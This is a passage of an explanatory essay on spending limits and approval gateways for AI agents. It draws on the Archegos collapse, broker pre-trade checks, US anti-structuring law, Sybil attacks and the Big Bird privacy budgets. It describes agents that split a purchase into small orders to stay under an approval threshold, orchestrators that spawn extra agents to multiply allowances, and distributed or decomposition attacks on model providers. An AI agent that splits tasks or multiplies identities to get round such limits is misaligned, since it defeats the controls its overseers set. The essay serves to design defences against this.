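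Archegos held such swaps with at least ten counterparties, which had little or no view of its positions elsewhere, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*. In March 2021 the shares it had bet on fell sharply. On 25 March it told its banks that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It defaulted the next day, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of the bank's board, puts the bank's part of the exposure at about $20 billion earlier that month, roughly a sixth of the total.

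In February, Archegos had told Credit Suisse that it held $6.6 billion in free cash and margin beyond what its banks then required. This gave the bank's credit staff some comfort, but the other banks could claim the same money. When Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion on 25 March, Archegos replied that other banks' demands had already used up its cash. Each bank could look at the same balance and find it sufficient, like A and B in the race for the last $100. Credit Suisse could rely only on the margin it held itself, and it had paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos between 11 and 19 March.

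One Credit Suisse analyst had seen that Archegos probably held the same shares through several banks. If the other banks demanded more margin, Archegos might have to sell, and the price would fall for all of them. A limit at each bank couldn't prevent this, because Credit Suisse's loss depended on how much Archegos held through the other banks.

The SEC (2022) charged Hwang with fraud and alleged that Archegos had repeatedly misled its banks about its exposure, which the SEC put at $160 billion at its peak. The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that Archegos had misstated the size of its largest position. Asking a client for its total is therefore a weak substitute for a common record, much as an AI agent's own report is weak evidence of what it has spent.

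The special committee concluded that Credit Suisse had ample warning from its own data and failed to act on it, so the banks' partial view doesn't fully explain its loss. The bank had a $20 million limit on one measure of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted, and by August 2020 that measure had reached almost $530 million. Staff distrusted the measure after the bank changed how it was calculated, and in early 2021 the bank raised the limit to $50 million. Archegos also exceeded another limit, based on a simulated market crash, almost every week from July 2020. The bank switched to a milder scenario, but Archegos still exceeded the limit, and the bank later doubled it.

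Netting also contributed. In 2019 the bank cut Archegos's margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%, partly because its swaps were mostly bets on falling prices and offset shares that Archegos held in another account. By September 2020 most of the swaps were bets on rising prices, but the average margin had dropped to 5.9%. The bank had the right to demand more margin but seldom did, for fear of losing the client.

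A common record of all the banks' positions would have revealed the $120 billion sooner, but it would have helped only if the banks had then enforced their limits. The same applies to a team of agents that uses several providers.

### What carries over to AI agents

The existing rules already treat an agent that trades securities for a regulated firm as an algorithm, and ESMA's guidance leaves the firm responsible for it. But neither the market access rule nor RTS 6 covers an agent that buys chairs or calls a language model.

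| Feature | Securities trading | AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Form of an action | An order for a quantity of a named security | Any request that one of the agent's tools accepts |
| Largest possible loss | The price of a purchase, but no maximum for a short sale | The maximum charge for a purchase, but often unknown for other actions |
| Gatekeeper | A broker with a legal duty to check | Whoever runs the agents, if they choose to have a gateway |
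| Record of the outcome | Immediate trade reports | A receipt that may be late, missing or unclear |
| Emergency stop | Cancels unexecuted orders at every exchange | Stops the agents, while each seller has its own rules on cancellation |

A broker's check is simple because every standard purchase order has a quantity and a price, which the software can multiply and add to a total. An agent's tools, however, may place an order, send an email or run a command that starts 50 paid jobs. Before a gateway can add these up, someone has to write a rule for each kind of request that calculates its maximum charge. The gateway should refuse any request it has no rule for.

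The lack of a maximum loss is a deeper problem. No sum of money fully represents the harm of deleting a customer database or disclosing a secret, so an exposure limit can't be used to decide whether to allow either action. The risk scores in *Bounded Agents* are meant to represent such harm, but they are estimates, whereas a broker can read an order's price from the order itself. Trading firms face a milder version of the problem with short sales, where they deposit margin against an estimated loss and may still lose more. For irreversible actions, a ban or a limit on the number of actions is easier to enforce than a limit on estimated harm.

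A broker is also harder to bypass than most gateways. An investor normally has to trade on an exchange through a member, which can face a penalty if it skips the checks. An agent that has a company's card number can pay a shop directly, and the shop has no duty to check whether the company's other agents have already spent the budget. To make agents pay through the gateway, the operator has to keep payment credentials inside it.

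Exclusive control carries over to AI agents with little change. The agents and their orchestrator should not be able to raise their own limits or edit the gateway's settings, just as a broker's customer can't. If the user wants to allow an order that the gateway has refused, the EU's approach is safer than Credit Suisse's, because it allows only that order and leaves the limit in place for the next one.

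US regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, included a section on the market access rule and a new one on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), notes that autonomous agents may need new kinds of supervision, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

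Some firms are exploring agents that devise trading strategies and place orders, with varying amounts of human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA's concerns include agents that exceed the authority their users meant to give them and decisions that are hard to trace through many steps. A pre-trade limit can contain the losses from a decision nobody can explain, because the check needs only the order and the current exposure. After a limit blocks an order, staff still need to trace it to decide which agent to stop. At Knight, the account that collected the unexplained trades also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from.

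## Splitting a task to stay under the limit

Task splitting means dividing an activity so that each part stays below a limit that the whole would exceed. A broker can check a customer's total because it knows which orders belong to that customer. With AI agents, it is often unclear which actions belong together, and that makes task splitting possible. The parts can look exactly like those of an honestly divided task, so whoever sets a limit has to specify which actions the gateway adds together.

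### Six purchases of $90

Suppose a company gives an office a budget of $500 and requires a manager to approve any purchase above $100. Maya, an employee, wants a $540 desk that a shop sells as six $90 modules. If her agents order the whole desk at once, the order needs approval and exceeds the budget. If they order one module at a time, no order reaches $100, so the manager never sees them, but the total is still $540, which is over the budget.

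A shared ledger would enforce the $500 budget, because it adds every order, however small, to the same total. After five modules the total is $450, and the gateway refuses the sixth. But by then the agents have spent $450 without approval on a desk that is missing a piece, because the approval rule applies to each order separately.

Now suppose five employees each need a $90 lamp. The agents place five orders for $90, just as they did for the first five modules, and may use the same shop. These are separate purchases, and the manager probably doesn't want to review them. The two sets of orders differ only in what they are for.

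An agent may also split an order without intending to deceive. If its task is to buy a desk and the gateway refuses a $540 order, it may see six smaller orders as an ordinary solution.

### Choosing what to add together

The unit of aggregation is what actions must have in common for a limit to count them together. Let c(a) be the cost of action a and g(a) the group it belongs to. A limit L then requires, for every group k:

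(sum of c(a) over every action a with g(a) = k) ≤ L.

An approval threshold uses the same sum, but an order that exceeds L goes to the manager instead of being refused outright.

Suppose Maya asks her colleague Omar to order two of the modules, and nobody has yet enforced the budget:

| Order | Day | Agent | Session | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | A | 1 | Maya |
| 2 | Monday | A | 1 | Maya |
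| 3 | Monday | B | 1 | Maya |
| 4 | Tuesday | B | 2 | Maya |
| 5 | Tuesday | C | 3 | Omar |
| 6 | Wednesday | C | 3 | Omar |

The largest total that the gateway finds depends on the unit:

| Unit | Largest total | Why it can miss part of the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Single order | $90 | The shop sells the modules separately |
| Agent | $180 | An orchestrator can start more agents |
| Session | $270 | A user can start a new session |
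| Day | $270 | An agent can order the rest tomorrow |
| User | $360 | A colleague can place some of the orders |
| Beneficiary | $540 | An order may not name the person who will use the item |
| Purpose | $540 | An agent can describe the same purpose in different words |

Every unit except the single order gives a total above $100, so totaling the orders by any of the others would have alerted the manager. But if six agents had each ordered on a different day, the totals by agent and by day would have been $90. Only the totals by beneficiary and by purpose show that the desk costs more than the whole budget.

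A unit can also be too broad. If the approval rule added up everyone's orders, the manager would have to approve nearly everything after the first $100, including the lamps. The time window involves the same tradeoff. A threshold of $100 per user per week lets each user spend up to $5,200 a year without approval, while $100 per user per year would require the manager to approve routine orders for printer paper.

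Purpose is closest to what the manager cares about, but software can't observe it and has to rely on labels. The company can combine units, for instance by requiring approval when one user's orders exceed $100 in a week or the office's orders from one shop exceed $200 in a month. Each extra rule catches some splits that the others miss, but also flags more legitimate orders. The $500 budget still limits the damage from any split that gets past all the rules.

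### How US law treats divided cash payments

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, though customers may deposit more than that. Some may split their deposits to avoid the report, so the law specifies which transactions a bank must add together.

According to the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank has to include all its US branches, but it counts cash in and cash out separately. For one customer, the rule works as follows:

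| Transactions | Does the rule require a report? |
|---|---|
| Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows they are for the same person |
| Deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | Yes, on the same condition, because weekend deposits count toward the next business day |
| A $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal on Monday | No |
| Deposits of $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday | No |
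| Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 at two different banks on Monday | No |

The rule therefore adds together only transactions that share a beneficiary, a bank, a business day and a direction of payment. On its own, it would let a customer deposit exactly $10,000 every business day, or about $2.5 million a year, without a report.

Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making structuring a separate offence. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids people to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another US law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The regulatory definition, which the FFIEC's *Appendix G* quotes for bank examiners, covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more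 institutions and on one or more days. The person's purpose connects the transactions, so the offence needs no fixed time window or minimum total.

The same deposits can be legal or criminal depending on that purpose. The FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should not assume this is structuring, but should look at the account's history and other information about the customer. Physical evidence, such as consecutive numbers or the same handwriting on money orders, can also connect payments. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, said jointly with the banking regulators that amounts near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash report.

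Proving purpose can be difficult, and courts have disagreed about how much a defendant must know. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the cash but could accept a cashier's check, which a bank issues and guarantees. Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report large cash payments, so he bought checks for less than $10,000 each from different banks. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but the Court reversed his conviction because the trial court had not required the government to prove that he knew structuring was illegal.

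The Court called structuring "not inevitably nefarious", since someone might make small deposits out of fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. It also recalled an 1862 tax of two cents on any check for $20 or more. A person who owed $20 could legally avoid the tax by writing two $10 checks. Congress responded to the ruling the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report, not that the defendant knew this was a crime, according to *Structuring*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors.

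The Treasury is considering raising the threshold and taking into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

A company could similarly use two rules for its agents. The gateway can apply an aggregation rule automatically, because the rule requires only amounts, dates and names. A rule against deliberate splitting requires someone to investigate, often after the agents have spent the money. The gateway's records can help, since a refused order for $540 followed by six orders for $90 each gives the manager good reason to ask questions. If Maya told her agents to keep each order under $100 so that nobody would have to approve it, those instructions may be enough to show that the splitting was deliberate. The company can discipline Maya, but it can't count on the threat of punishment to deter an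 agent, so it still needs the automatic limit.

### One party with many identities

Even a well-chosen unit fails if one party can appear to be several. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, an actual participant in a network, from an identity, which is how that participant appears to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. The paper is about networks that protect a file by storing copies on several computers. If one computer poses as three, it may end up holding all three copies and could then destroy them all.

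The consequence for a spending limit is simple. If each identity may spend c, someone with m identities can spend:

m × c.

With an allowance of $100 per account, a person with ten accounts can spend $1,000 without exceeding the limit on any of them.

Douceur asks whether computers can tell identities apart without a trusted authority. One approach is to give each identity a task that uses up most of an ordinary computer's capacity, such as a hard puzzle. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

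- Someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. If the puzzle is easy enough for a basic laptop, a person with the power of 1,000 laptops can pass as 1,000 people.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, there is no maximum. One computer can pass the test under one name and then use the same capacity to pass under the next.
- If the network accepts anyone whom q existing members vouch for, a group of q dishonest members can vouch for an unlimited number of false identities.
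- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even one weak computer can obtain several identities by approaching different groups of members in turn. With 100 honest members and q = 5, it can obtain 20.

Douceur concludes that a large network can't realistically exclude false identities without some central authority. That authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses. If the allocation rules change, the system may lose its protection even though nobody has changed it.

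For AI agents the problem is worse, because an orchestrator can start another agent, with its own allowance, in seconds.

### How a common limit can shut others out

When each identity has its own limit, the total that can be spent grows with the number of identities. A global cap on everyone's spending prevents this, but it lets one party use up the whole amount and leave nothing for the others.

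If five employees share $500 first come, first served, one of them can spend all of it in the first minute. Dividing the money equally among accounts doesn't help if accounts are free to open. If that employee opens 95 more, there are 100 accounts with $5 each. The employee controls 96 of them, or $480, and the other four employees have $5 each.

The designers of the Attribution API, a proposed web standard, faced this dilemma. The API is meant to let advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases without tracking individual people. The browser gives each advertiser a privacy budget, which limits how much the advertiser's statistics can reveal about one person. The browser deducts from this budget before releasing each report and sends only empty reports once the budget runs out.

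*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this design. If n advertisers with a budget of ε each combine their results, their total privacy loss can reach nε. *Big Bird* also proves that separate budgets can fail even when advertisers don't cooperate. One advertiser's results may influence its bids for ad space, which affect the ads a person sees and therefore the data that another advertiser measures later.

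A single budget for all advertisers would bound the total loss, but anyone can register web domains, and an attacker with enough of them could exhaust a person's budget and stop honest advertisers from measuring anything. The Big Bird system therefore adds quotas for the sites that show ads and for those that sell products. It also limits how many of these quotas each genuine user action can activate. An attacker's effect then depends on how often real people interact with its sites, not on how many domains it owns. Tholoniat and colleagues report that the system kept giving honest advertisers useful results during attacks, and the draft standard has adopted its method.

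### Four remedies and their costs

Charging for identities can discourage people from creating extra ones, but only if the fee is high enough. If an account costs k and its allowance is worth c to the holder, another account is worth opening whenever c is greater than k. A $10 fee for a $100 allowance of company money still leaves a gain of $90. A $100 fee would remove the gain but also deter honest newcomers. A deposit returned after a period of good behaviour would be fairer, although someone with enough money could still pay for many accounts. Instead of charging money, Big Bird relies on genuine user actions, which honest sites receive in the normal course of business.

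Another remedy is the shared accounting described earlier, which can charge every sub-agent's spending to the person at the top of its chain of delegation. The system must then prevent that person from having several top-level accounts. An employer can do this easily because it knows its staff, but a public website that accepts any email address may have to ask for identity documents, which reduces privacy and excludes people who don't have them.

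Reserving part of the budget for each party prevents any one party from using it all. Suppose each of the five employees has $60 reserved and they share the remaining $200. One employee can use at most $260, and the other four still have $60 each. However, up to $240 may sit unused when only one person needs to buy something. Reserves also depend on a reliable list of people, because if each of the 100 accounts received $60, the company would have promised $6,000 from a $500 budget.

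Human review can take purpose into account, so a manager could approve five lamps and question five desk modules. But the manager has to see the related orders together, because someone who receives six separate $90 requests over a week, mixed in with other work, may approve them all. A reviewer's time is also a shared budget that one party can exhaust. If the manager can review 20 requests a day, an agent that submits 200 will delay everyone behind it by ten days. The company can prevent this by limiting how many requests each person can have waiting.

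For the office, the employer could combine accounts tied to its staff list, a small reserve for each person and a manager's review of grouped orders. A service open to the public can't use a staff list, so it would have to rely more on identities that are difficult or expensive to obtain, and accept that some people will get more than their share.

### Why harm often has no total

All these remedies assume that the gateway can assign each action a number and add the numbers up. This works for money, because two purchases together cost the sum of their prices, but harm often isn't additive.

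Suppose a company has two files, one listing employees' names by staff number and the other listing salaries by staff number. Someone would need both files to work out what each employee earns. Adding up the harm of disclosing each file alone gives zero, which is far too low. Adding can also overstate the harm, since sending the salary details to the same person twice does little more harm than sending them once.

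The gateway could give each file a risk score and refuse any combination above a limit, but in some cases no scores work. Suppose there are two departments, each with its own staff numbers. Department 1 has a file of names with score x₁ and a file of salaries with score y₁, and the scores for department 2 are x₂ and y₂. Names and salaries from the same department are harmful together, but names from one department and salaries from the other are not. With a limit L, the scores would have to satisfy:

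x₁ + y₁ > L and x₂ + y₂ > L, to block the harmful pairs.

x₁ + y₂ ≤ L and x₂ + y₁ ≤ L, to allow the harmless pairs.

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the four scores total more than 2L, but adding the two in the second shows that they total at most 2L. These can't both be true, so any choice of scores either allows a harmful pair or blocks a harmless one.

Some harms can be measured in amounts that add up. Privacy loss in Big Bird is an example, because the system adds random noise to the statistics before anyone sees them, which makes it possible to prove how much a series of answers may reveal. The sum is an upper limit on what others can learn about a person, not a measure of how much that person would suffer from it. No comparable calculation exists for most of what an agent can do, such as sending emails or changing files.

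For the salary files, a rule against particular combinations, like those in *Bounded Agents*, works better than a limit on the total. But someone has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance, and the gateway has to link the requests for both files to the same person. If that person uses two accounts that the gateway can't connect, each request looks harmless.

Providers of AI models have the same problem when users split harmful requests across sessions or accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that monitoring across accounts detected such misuse earlier than checking each session separately, though the advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. When a provider can't link the identities, monitoring requests can't reliably stop such misuse without also refusing too many legitimate users, according to *Decomposition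 Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026).
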